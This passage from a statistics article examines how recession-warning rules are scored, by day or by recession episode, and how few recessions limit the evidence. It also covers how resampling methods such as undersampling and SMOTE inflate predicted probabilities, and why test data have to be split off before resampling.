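| 2001 | 100% | 11% |
| 2007–09 | 86% | 42% |
| 2020 | 100% | 55% |

The eight recall figures average 84.5%. If the 2,104 days were independent trials, the standard error of that average, its typical sampling error, would be 0.8 percentage points. It is 5.8 points when each recession counts as one observation and the error is estimated from the variation among the eight figures. By that estimate, the 2,104 days provide about as precise an estimate of recall as 38 independent days would. Leaving out the 1973–75 recession raises the average to 89%.

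Published margins of error often ignore how few recessions the data contain. Lahiri and Yang give a formula for the standard error of the Kuipers score that treats every day as a separate trial. At the 0.91% threshold, the standard error is about 0.007 on a score of 0.67, which is implausibly precise for a sample of eight recessions. They prefer daily data partly because it supplies more observations, but 22 times as many observations still cover the same recessions. Their comparison of targets gives a ROC area of 0.91 with daily data and 0.92 with monthly data. Runs of recession or expansion months also complicate resampling, because neighbouring months are nearly identical.

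### Counting recessions instead of days

The alternative is to score by episode. Recall is then the share of recessions that had a warning, and precision is the share of warning spells followed by a recession. A spell is a run of warnings counted once, however long it lasts.

Counting by day and counting by episode give very different results for an inverted yield curve. By day, the 0% threshold has a recall of 50% and a precision of 63%. By episode, on Phillips's count of inversions from 1969 to 2020, both are eight out of eight. Including the inversion of 2022–24 lowers precision by day to about 47%. By episode, precision falls only to eight out of nine, or 89%, because the inversion counts as a single false alarm.

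Stekler and Ye (2016), in *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, make the case for episode scoring. They argue that classifying every month correctly or incorrectly does not reveal whether an indicator signalled a particular recession in advance. To show the difference, they estimated recession probabilities from the term spread for January 1960 to August 2013, and scored the same probabilities both ways. (The monthly precision figures here are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages.)

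| Warn when the probability reaches | Recall by month | Precision by month | Recessions caught | Signals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 42% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| 40% | 37% | 46% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 50% | 20% | 43% | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 (60%) |

At 30%, the model flags only half of the recession months but catches every recession. Some of the improvement comes from looser scoring, since the episode score counts a signal as correct if a recession occurs at any time in the following twelve months. Stekler and Ye still call the result mixed, because catching all eight recessions also means seven false signals.

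Episode scoring also needs definitions that scoring by day does not, and they can change the result.

- **Where one spell ends and the next begins.** An indicator that wobbles around its threshold can produce a dozen spells in a year. Stekler and Ye recount that researchers in the 1950s already found that treating every dip in an indicator as a signal gave a very large number of false predictions, so they required the dip to last several months. Michaillat starts a new spell only after the indicator has fallen all the way back to zero.
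- **Which warnings belong to which recession.** Michaillat accepts a first warning at any time between the end of the previous recession and the end of the current one. After a ten-year expansion, that is a generous window. A bank that needs a year's notice would want a narrower one.
- **How to measure lead time.** The usual measure is the start of the recession minus the date of the first warning, which is negative for a late warning. The average covers only recessions that the rule caught, so a rule that misses the hard ones can have the better average lead. The number of misses has to appear next to it.

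Whether a rule detects a recession can depend on how the end of a spell is defined. The Michez rule, which Michaillat published with Emmanuel Saez in 2025, uses the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in job vacancies as its indicator. Under the 2025 definition, a spell ends when the indicator drops back below its threshold, and the rule could detect both the 1980 and 1981–82 recessions. Michaillat's newer definition requires the indicator to return to zero, which it did not do between those recessions, so the rule cannot detect the second one.

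### Fifteen recessions without an error

Michaillat's October 2026 paper is the most thorough recent attempt to build a classifier that gets every episode right. He built 95,832 indicators from two series, the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate. Each indicator measures how far unemployment has risen from a recent low, how far vacancies have fallen from a recent high, or a mix of the two. The indicators also differ in the amount of smoothing, the length of the lookback period, and whether they measure changes in points or percentages. He then tried 10,000 thresholds on each, giving more than 958 million classifiers.

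He calls a classifier "perfect" if it detects all 15 recessions from April 1929 to December 2025, with warnings at acceptable times and no false alarms. About 1% of the indicators (1,028) achieve this over some range of thresholds. None of the 4,356 indicators based on unemployment alone does, so no variant of the Sahm rule in his search is perfect.

All the perfect classifiers fit the past equally well. To choose among them, Michaillat compared 34 selection methods by how well the classifiers they selected would have done on recessions outside the data used for selection. He then simulated the procedure from January 1978, when the NBER's committee was new, using only the data up to each date. The probability of recession turns positive when the indicator crosses the bottom of its threshold range and reaches 100% when it crosses the top.

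| Recession began | Probability turned positive | Probability reached 100% | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
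| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| (no recession) | October 2023 | July 2024 | (none) |

The procedure detected all six recessions and gave one false alarm, for the labour market slowdown of 2023–24. The first warnings came 1.2 months after the start of the recession on average, and certainty came after 4.8 months, compared with 6.3 months for the NBER.

The count of six out of six depends on what counts as a catch. Certainty came before the NBER's announcement in only four of the recessions. In 1982 it came five months late. In 1980 it came with the data for June, the month of the announcement, but the government publishes June's figures in July. Certainty came before the recession was over in five of the six, the exception being the pandemic recession, which ended in April 2020.

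Michaillat cautions that the test is out of sample only in a limited sense, since he "had seen the full history of the data" before starting. The simulated forecaster of 1978 chooses from a list of indicators that an economist drew up in the 2020s. The idea of taking the smaller of the two labour market signals comes from his 2025 paper with Saez, and the simulation selected an indicator of that type in 1978 and again from 1995 onwards. A real forecaster in 1978 might not have considered such an indicator.

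Michaillat also froze the classifier selected in 1978 and ran it unchanged to 2026. It caught all six recessions, though it was slow to reach certainty. Outside recessions, its probability rose above zero only during the 2023–24 slowdown, when it peaked at 42%. This check does support the procedure, because catching the six recessions did not depend on later retraining.

Indicators with a perfect record on past recessions often failed later, however. Of the 5,797 that were perfect on data up to 1977, only 34% were still perfect after the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. Nearly all of these stayed perfect through the next three recessions. The pandemic then eliminated 21% of those that remained, and the 2023–24 slowdown, which was not a recession, eliminated another 32%. The classifier that the simulation had used since 1995 was among those eliminated, despite a clean record on all 15 recessions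 up to 2021.

The replacement has no errors on record either, but only by a small margin. Its indicator peaked at 0.47 percentage points during the slowdown, below the 0.53 threshold for certainty. Its probability for 2023–24 is 0% only because Michaillat's procedure raised the lower threshold from 0.35 to 0.47 after the fact. Raising the threshold was a sensible way to learn from a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the new classifier would have avoided that mistake.

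### What six out of six is compatible with

Suppose a procedure catches each recession with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it catches six in a row is p⁶. If p is 54%, so that the procedure misses nearly half of all recessions, it still has a 2.5% chance of catching all six. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for recall excludes any value of p that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For six out of six, the interval runs from 54% to 100%.

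| Result | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 22% to 96% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 6 of 7 | 86% | 42% to 99.6% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 63% to 100% |
| 8 of 9 | 89% | 52% to 99.7% |
| 8 of 15 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |

Michaillat's classifier has a precision of six out of seven, which is compatible with a true value as low as 42%. The simulated probability returned to zero in January 2025, then rose to 12% in September and stayed there through December. If every positive probability counts as a warning, this is a second false spell unless the NBER eventually dates a recession to that time. Precision would then be six out of eight, with an interval from 35% to 97%.

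The table also shows how hard it is to tell which of two models is better. The intervals for catching four of six recessions and six of six largely overlap, even though the measured recalls are 67% and 100%. Billakanti and Shin's test period has four recessions, so even a model that caught all of them could have a true recall as low as 40%. To show that recall is at least 90%, a model would have to catch 36 recessions in a row, which would take more than two centuries at the pace since 1929.

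These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because they assume that future recessions resemble past ones and that nobody chose the model using the recessions it is scored on. A rule fixed in 1928 that then caught 15 out of 15 recessions would have an interval from 78% to 100%. The same score is much weaker evidence for a rule picked from 958 million candidates for achieving it.

### What one false alarm did to the term spread

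Counted by episode, the false alarm of 2022–24 changed the term spread's record little. The earlier record of eight correct signals out of eight was compatible with a precision as low as 63%, so it was too short to show in 2022 that the spread was infallible. Eight out of nine is compatible with a precision as low as 52%. If each inversion had an 85% chance of preceding a recession, the chance of at least one false alarm in nine would be 77%.

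Refitting a model on the new data changed much more. Chinn's model, which uses a warning threshold of 33%, caught all seven recessions from 1969 to 2009 when fitted to data up to 2018. When fitted to the full sample, it misses the last three, which lowers its recall over those seven from 100% to 57%. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits than a constant probability would, fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

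The likely reason is that a long, deep inversion without a recession lowers the model's estimate of recession risk at any given spread. Since the early 1980s the curve has inverted only slightly before recessions, so the estimates for those three fell below 33%, while the estimate for the much deeper inversion of 2022–24 stayed above it. Part of the drop in performance therefore comes from keeping the old threshold. A forecaster who refits the model should also choose a new threshold, and a lower one would probably catch some of the missed recessions.

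Chinn and Ferrara tried to remove the false alarm by adding variables to a model based on the spread alone, whose pseudo-R² is 0.33 on data before 2020 and 0.26 on the full sample. Econbrowser reports the results:

- **The term premium**, the extra yield that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Its behaviour may have changed, but adding an estimate of it hardly improves the fit.
- **Expected unemployment.** If investors expect a slowdown, they expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, and this affects the spread. A model that includes the expected change in unemployment puts the probability for 2024 below a 40% threshold, but it misses the recession of 2007–09.
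- **The debt service ratio.** Adding it raises the pseudo-R² to 0.57 on the full sample and removes the false alarm. It also accounts for the missing recession in Germany, where the curve inverted as well.

The debt service ratio is the best candidate explanation for the missing recession. Borio and colleagues had already used it in 2020 to predict recessions, and Chinn and Ferrara (2024), in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, found that it substantially improved the fit to past data in many countries. But one missing recession cannot rule out other explanations, such as a changed economy or chance. Any variable that looked different in 2022–24 than before earlier recessions would remove the false alarm. The version fitted before 2020 caught three out of three recessions, which is compatible with a recall of 29%. The next deep inversion will test the variable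 better than refitting the model again.

### A GDP rule with four false alarms

Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, applied an earlier version of Michaillat's method to GDP figures as the government first published them. They found 137,457 perfect classifiers on the 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021. The two with the best combination of early and consistent timing signalled recessions about three months after they began, on average. The total isn't comparable with Michaillat's 1,028, because Sikand and Zhang count each threshold separately and he counts each indicator once.

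Sikand and Zhang then repeated the selection using only data up to 2004, which included ten recessions. The method picked one classifier, which gave four false alarms between 2005 and 2025. Their timing figures suggest that it also caught both recessions in that period, on average more than five months before the recessions began. If so, its precision was two out of six, with an interval from 4% to 78%.

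Trained on data up to 2014, the method did much better. Its five classifiers all detected the 2020 recession a month after it began and gave no false alarms. But detecting one recession out of one is compatible with any recall above 2.5%. Sikand and Zhang stopped at the 2005 window and attribute its weak result to changing business cycles. An equally good explanation is that thousands of rules fit ten recessions perfectly, and the selected rule was one of the many that did so partly by luck.

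### Tests on years without a recession

The NBER's chronology contains no recession after the one that ended in April 2020, and Michaillat's list, which runs to August 2026, has none. Since 1978, the NBER's committee has never taken more than 11 months to announce a recession, so one that began before 2026 would almost certainly be known by now, though one that began during 2026 might not be.

Recall is therefore undefined in any test of current-month classification on the years since then, and the never-warn rule gets a perfect score. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* (2026), a guest post, estimates yield curve models for several countries on data through 2021 and compares their forecasts from 2022 to early 2026 by Brier score. For the United States, every outcome in that window is zero so far, so the model with the lowest probabilities gets the best score, even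 if its probabilities would stay just as low before a real recession.

Michaillat's results show that such a test can mislead. He scored his 34 selection methods on six windows with recessions and on 2022–25, which has none. The best method in 2022–25 averages the 15 classifiers with the most consistent warning times, but it did worse than his overall winner in five of the six windows with recessions. In 1990–91, its monthly shortfalls from full certainty added up to 3.9 months, against 0.25 for the overall winner. A researcher with only the 2022–25 window would have chosen the slower method.

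Starting the test a little earlier doesn't help much. A window starting in 2015 adds only the pandemic recession, which lasted two months and had a cause that could not have been seen in interest rates. Chinn excludes it as atypical, while Phillips counts it as a success for the 2019 inversion. Because there are so few recessions, the choice of whether to count this one changes recall by ten points or more.

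Other countries provide more recessions to test a rule on, but a rule that works in one country may not work in another. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, found that the Sahm rule with its American threshold catches only four of Japan's 11 recessions since 1970, because Japanese unemployment moves much less. Countries are also not independent of one another. According to the guest post on Econbrowser, the yield curve inverted in 2022 in every country in its sample except Japan, often without a recession following. Counting each country without a recession as a separate failure of the yield curve would repeat the mistake of counting days, because one worldwide rise in interest rates probably caused most of the inversions.

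## What resampling does to a model's probabilities

Because recessions are rare, many modellers give them more influence in training. Resampling does this by dropping expansion cases or by copying or inventing recession cases. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts errors on recession cases more heavily. Neither method provides data on additional real recessions, and both tend to make a model's recession probabilities too high.

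Analysts usually resample for two reasons. Most learning methods minimise the total error over the training cases, so if 87% of those are negative, a method can reach a low total while fitting the positive cases badly. Also, a well-calibrated model seldom gives a rare event a probability above 50%, so at the default threshold of 50% it may hardly ever warn, even if it ranks months well by recession risk.

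### Four ways to rebalance the training data

Suppose a forecaster trains a model on the days of the running example. (The term spread rule needs no training, but a model that combines the spread with other series would.) Balancing the classes 1:1 gives these training sets:

| Method | Positive days | Negative days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,104 | 13,714 |
| Random undersampling | 2,104 | 2,104 |
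| Random oversampling | 13,714, each real day about 6.5 times | 13,714 |
| SMOTE | 13,714, of which 11,610 are synthetic | 13,714 |
| Class weighting | 2,104, each counted 6.5 times | 13,714 |

Random undersampling keeps every positive day and a random sample of the negative ones. Here it discards 73% of the data, which makes training faster and reduces memory use. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a model trained on all heatwave cases and only a tenth of the others, partly for that reason.

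Random oversampling draws positive days at random, with replacement, until there are as many positive days as negative ones. It loses no information, but a flexible model may fit the repeated days too closely and do worse on new ones.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new cases instead of copies. Chawla and colleagues published it in 2002, and by November 2026 more than 34,000 works had cited it, according to Intharah and colleagues. The procedure is short:

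1. Take a positive case.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other positive cases, usually five.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random.
4. Place a new case at a random point on the straight line between the two, and label it positive.
5. Repeat until the classes have the desired ratio.

Suppose one recession case has a spread of −0.2 and a recent rise in unemployment of 0.4 points, and a neighbouring recession case has a spread of 0.6 and a rise of 0.2 points. A synthetic case a quarter of the way from the first to the second has a spread of 0.0 and a rise of 0.35 points. These varied cases are meant to cause less overfitting than exact copies. SMOTE works best for continuous variables, because a point halfway between two categories may describe something that can't exist.

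Class weighting multiplies the training error on each positive day, here by 6.5. For a method such as logistic regression, this has the same effect on the fit as including the day 6.5 times, without enlarging the dataset.

### Why a 10% risk becomes 42%

If 100 of 1,000 days with the same model inputs turn out positive, the true risk on those days is 10%. Undersampling to 1:1 keeps all 100 positive days and a random 15.3% of the 900 negative days, or about 138. The training data then contains 238 of these days, 100 of them positive, so a model that learns it correctly will give them a probability of 42%.

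In general, if the modeller keeps a share b of the expansion cases, a true probability p turns into

q = p / (p + b(1 − p))

In the running example b is 2,104 / 13,714, or 0.153:

| True risk | Risk after balancing to 1:1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 13.3% (the average day) | 50% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 87% |

The shift is simpler to express in odds. Undersampling divides the number of expansion cases by 1/b, which is 6.5 here, and so multiplies the odds of recession by 6.5. Copying each recession case 6.5 times, or giving it a weight of 6.5, has the same effect. Milder rebalancing shifts the odds less. For example, keeping half of the expansion cases doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 10% to 18%.

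The shift leaves the order of the days unchanged, so in principle it doesn't affect the ROC area or the precision-recall area, but it changes which days exceed a fixed threshold. A forecaster who balances the data and warns at 50% warns on the same days as one who leaves the data alone and warns at 13.3%. Both forecasters therefore give a missed recession day 6.5 times the weight of a false alarm, as balanced accuracy does.

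Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = bq / (bq + 1 − q)

This turns 42% back into 10%. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) credits this version to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015), and notes that it is exact only if the model has learned the undersampled data perfectly, because it does not fix the model's own errors. Even so, when Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on simulated data and a large stroke trial in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

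### How closely real models follow the formula

Medical researchers have done most of the work on how resampling affects probabilities, because doctors act on a patient's estimated risk and not just on a yes or no. Their studies often report a calibration intercept, which converts into the factor by which a model overstates the odds of the event, ideally 1.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained logistic regressions on 2,695 women, 19% of whom had cancer, to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They tested the models on another 674 women. By the formula, a 1:1 balance should make the odds 4.2 times too high. The odds were actually too high by factors ranging from 3.7 with SMOTE to 4.5 with undersampling, and were about right without rebalancing. Operating on every patient with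 a risk of 30% or more according to the rebalanced models would have been worse than operating on nobody, using the relative harms of unnecessary surgery and missed cancers implied by that threshold.

The same team simulated 24 scenarios with different sample sizes, numbers of predictors and event rates. When 1% of cases were positive, the formula predicted that rebalanced models would overstate the odds by a factor of 99, and they typically did so by a factor of 90 or more.

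Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the test to more kinds of model and to real data. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, where between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases were positive. They balanced the training data to 1:1 in three ways, and tested on data with the original mix. Three of their models show how well the formula holds up:

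| Factor by which odds are too high | Formula | Undersampling | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 8 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 24 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 21 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Undersampling roughly matches the formula in all three rows, but SMOTE does so only for logistic regression. The diabetes model's odds are only about six times too high, so correcting them with the formula, which would divide them by 24, would leave them about four times too low.

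The formula assumes that the class mix has changed but the distribution of cases within each class has not. Random undersampling meets this condition, because a random draw of expansion cases still resembles expansion cases in general. SMOTE doesn't, because it creates new cases on lines between real ones, and theoretical work that Intharah and colleagues review shows that these cases do not in general follow the distribution of the rare class. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a simple check. If only the class mix has changed, the ROC area must be the same on the old and new data.

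The result for copying in the last row probably comes from how trees work. A deep tree can isolate a single patient in its own branch, where six copies give the same answer as one, so copying raises the predicted risk only for near-identical patients. A logistic regression can't isolate a patient this way, so copying raises its probabilities for all patients.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the correction on SMOTE using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across ten probability bands. Boosted trees trained on SMOTE data had an error of 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. On one dataset, about incomes, the error rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu suggests the change in the rare class's distribution as a possible cause, and the pattern in Andersen and colleagues' models fits that explanation.

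### Rebalancing seldom improves the ranking

In most tests, rebalancing does not make a model better at telling the two classes apart. If it did, the inflated probabilities would be acceptable, since a modeller can correct them afterwards. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that the median ROC area was never higher with rebalancing than without it. Undersampling often lowered the area, most of all when events were rare and there were many predictors.

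Andersen and colleagues found a median change in ROC area of −0.002 for copying, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The median increase in Brier score ranged from 0.029 to 0.080. In the diabetes task, undersampling left the ROC area of the boosted trees at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving every patient the average risk in the data, 4%, would have scored 0.038. The one clear gain in ranking was in a dataset of 3.7 million blood sugar readings, where undersampling raised a random forest's ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.19.

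The effect depends on the learning method. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios 2,000 times each and compared six learning methods, with and without four kinds of resampling. These are the median ROC areas in a scenario where 2% of cases are positive:

| Learning method | No resampling | Undersampling | Copying | SMOTE |
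|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, but only to 0.84, which logistic regression had reached on the original data. The simulated data suit logistic regression, so this ranking may not carry over to other problems. Boosted trees got worse with every kind of resampling.

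Intharah and colleagues ran the widest recent test of SMOTE, with 106 datasets and six learning methods. Compared with no resampling, SMOTE gave a higher ROC area in 49.7% of the 636 combinations of dataset and method, and a higher precision-recall area in 34.3%. It worsened the Brier score in 73.9%. They also tested it on a tabular foundation model, which is pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables and needs little tuning. SMOTE lowered the model's median ROC area by 0.017 and its precision-recall area by 0.032.

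An older benchmark did find gains from oversampling. In 2019 Kovács compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, and Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the average ROC area of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. These gains are large, but all four learning methods in the benchmark were relatively weak, and it included no random forest or boosted trees. Later studies that compared weak and strong methods found that rebalancing helps weak methods but does little for strong ones. Rebalancing is therefore probably worth trying for someone who has to use a single decision tree.

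### The case for resampling

The most reliable benefit of resampling is higher recall at a fixed threshold of 50%. In the ovarian cancer study, logistic regression trained on the original data detected 31% of the cancers at that threshold, while the models trained on rebalanced data detected between 69% and 75%. F1 often rises too. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE raised F1 in 62% of the combinations and the geometric mean of recall and specificity in 84%.

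A forecaster can get the same benefit by lowering the threshold instead of resampling. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered it to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, and got recall and specificity similar to those from resampling. With random forests and boosted trees, Intharah and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by about 0.04. They also examined 71 studies that proposed new oversampling methods. Only three of these tested a moved threshold, and none reported a measure of calibration.

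In 2012 and 2014, Wallace and Dahabreh raised a more serious objection to leaving the data alone. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), they argued that models trained on unbalanced data underestimate the probabilities of rare cases even when calibration looks good overall, and they proposed a separate Brier score for each class. But a calibrated model should give a fairly low probability to many cases that turn out positive, because nothing beforehand distinguished them from similar cases that turned out negative. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reply that a lower Brier score on the rare class only means that the model gave those cases probabilities closer to 1, which any method that inflates all probabilities will do.

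Undersampling is better justified when the data are too large to train on in full. The heatwave forecasters undersampled and then converted the probabilities back, which is sound as long as enough cases remain. Resampling may also be the only option if the software returns labels without probabilities and offers neither class weights nor a choice of threshold.

### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

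Recalibration fits a second, simple model to improve the first model's probabilities, using cases with the original class mix. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls.

Liu makes the best case that recalibration solves the problem. The study covers five public datasets, with between 1.9 and 70 negative cases per positive one, and two tree-based methods. These are the average results:

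| Training | Calibration error | ROC area | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Copying | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

Liu concludes that SMOTE does little harm to calibration, that its gains in ranking and F1 usually outweigh this harm, and that one recalibration step corrects it. The harm is small here, which agrees with the modest factors for boosted trees in Andersen and colleagues' results. The rest of the argument is weaker, because the gains disappear after recalibration. The ROC area is 0.848, against 0.850 for the model trained without SMOTE, and F1 is lower than before. Part of the loss arises because Liu set aside 30% of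 the training data for recalibration.

Liu also compares the recalibrated SMOTE models with untouched models that were not recalibrated. Boosted trees are often poorly calibrated, so recalibration would probably have improved the untouched models too. In a smaller check with random forests on two of the datasets, the recalibrated SMOTE model and the untouched model had the same calibration error, 0.032.

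Undersampling damaged calibration much more, raising the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset, which had 34 positive cases out of 2,417. Liu blames the tiny training set, because another balanced sample of about 50 cases gave nearly the same error. But balancing shifted the probabilities in both samples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the small sample size. A model that learned nothing from a balanced sample and gave every case a 50% probability would have an error of about 0.49 on this dataset, so the shift could account for most of the damage.

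Carriero and colleagues found that rebalanced models were never better calibrated on average than untouched ones, and that recalibration did not always restore their calibration. Their recalibration shifts every log-odds by the same amount, which corrects probabilities that are too high overall but not ones that are too spread out, with high ones too high and low ones too low. The calibration slope measures this spread. It is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and below 1 when the probabilities are too extreme. In the scenario with 2% positive cases, SMOTE lowered the slope for boosted trees from 0.84 to 0.22, and the shift did not change it. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the same kind of shift on logistic regression. It removed the overestimate almost completely, but the probabilities after SMOTE were still too extreme.

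These findings conflict less than they seem to. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can both compress probabilities that are too spread out, which a uniform shift can't do. But they need more data, including positive cases that the first model hasn't seen, and holding those cases out leaves fewer for training even though they are already scarce.

Recalibration doesn't change the resampled model's ranking, except for ties. If that ranking is no better than the original model's, resampling and recalibrating achieve nothing that lowering the original model's threshold would not. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also say that resampling followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking.

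Class weighting is the mildest option in Liu's table, and Liu recommends it over resampling when calibration matters. That advice applies to the tree methods Liu tested. In a logistic regression, weights inflate the odds by the same factor as copying, so the probabilities need the same correction.

### Split first, then resample

A modeller must set aside the test data before resampling, and resample only the training data. Resampling first lets information about the test cases into the training data, which is called leakage.

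Copying positive days before the split leaks test cases into the training set. If a modeller copies the 2,104 positive days until there are 13,714 and then assigns a random 20% of all days to the test set, each positive test day has on average more than five identical copies elsewhere in the data. Nearly every one will have at least one copy in the training set, so the model can score well by memorising. SMOTE leaks less obviously, by creating training cases on the line between a case later assigned to the test set and its neighbour. Undersampling before the split leaks nothing, but it gives the test set the wrong class mix.

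Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110. The researchers resampled before splitting in 46 of these papers, resampled only the training data in 41, and did not say which they did in 23. After weighting for the number of papers published in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications resample before splitting (95% interval 26% to 48%). Only nine of the 110 papers compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold, and only two checked calibration.

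Vandewiele and colleagues found more than 20 studies in which leakage had produced nearly perfect predictions of premature birth. The scores fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared resampling before the split with resampling after it. They found eight, and resampling before the split had inflated the results in all of them.

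In cross-validation, a modeller splits the data several times and tests on a different part each time. The modeller has to redo the resampling within each training part. Any threshold or recalibration curve also has to be chosen or fitted within each training part, but on data with the original class mix.

### Leave the test set alone

Rebalancing the test set is a separate mistake that can happen without leakage. Intharah and colleagues found that 46 of the 110 papers reported results on resampled test data.

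Suppose someone tests the rule with the 0.91% threshold on all 2,104 positive days in Lahiri and Yang's data and an equal number of negative days, drawn at random. The rule and its success on each class are the same as before, but several of its scores improve a great deal:

| | Real class mix | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Negative days | 13,714 | 2,104 |
| False alarms | 3,425 | about 525 |
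| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 87% | 50% |

On the balanced test set, about four in five warnings are right, and the rule seems to be 34 percentage points more accurate than never warning.

Randomly undersampling the test set adds some noise to recall, the false alarm rate and the ROC area but doesn't change them systematically. Applying SMOTE to the test set can bias all three, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. A recall of 90% on a mostly synthetic test set is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do on the next real case.

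A balanced test set also hides the shift in probabilities. Among days with a true risk of 10%, 42% are positive after the test set is undersampled to 1:1. A model trained on balanced data gives these days a probability of 42%, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the balanced test set. In real use, only 10% of the days given that probability are positive.

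## Whether to resample recession data

Lowering the classification threshold gives nearly all the extra recall that resampling gives, without changing the predicted probabilities. Resampling also discards the share of recession months in the data, which is information about the economy.

### Rarity as a property of the economy

Monthly data since 1945 contain few recession months because the economy was seldom in recession, so collecting more data from the same years would not raise their share. The NBER calls expansion "the normal state of the economy". According to the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, the average recession from 1945 to 2020 lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion 64.2 months.

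A simple two-state model, in which expansions and recessions each have their own fixed chance of ending each month, turns these averages into probabilities. A state that lasts L months on average ends with probability 1/L each month, which is 1.6% for expansions and 9.7% for recessions. In the long run the economy spends 10.3 / (10.3 + 64.2), or 13.8%, of its time in recession.

Undersampling to 1:1 keeps about 16% of the expansion months, so the average expansion shrinks to 10.3 months in the training data. Copying each recession month about six times stretches the average recession to 64.2 months instead. Read as histories, the three datasets describe very different economies:

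| | Actual record | Undersampled to 1:1 | Recession months copied to 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expansion | 64.2 months | 10.3 months | 64.2 months |
| Average recession | 10.3 months | 10.3 months | 64.2 months |
| Share of time in recession | 13.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Recessions in 60 years | about 10 | about 35 | about 6 |
| Chance that an expansion ends within 12 months | 17% | 71% | 17% |

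A balanced sample implies that recessions and expansions last equally long. That was nearly true in the United States between 1854 and 1919, but it has not been since.

People rebalance the data to a 1:1 mix to give the rare class more weight in training, not because they believe recessions are that common. That defence works as long as they use the model only to rank months. If they read its output as a probability, or warn whenever it exceeds 50%, the false recession rate affects the result.

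A forecaster may expect recessions to be rarer or more common in future than the historical share implies. That would justify adjusting a model's probabilities to a stated share, such as 10% or 20%, but hardly to 50%.

### Samples that researchers balance on purpose

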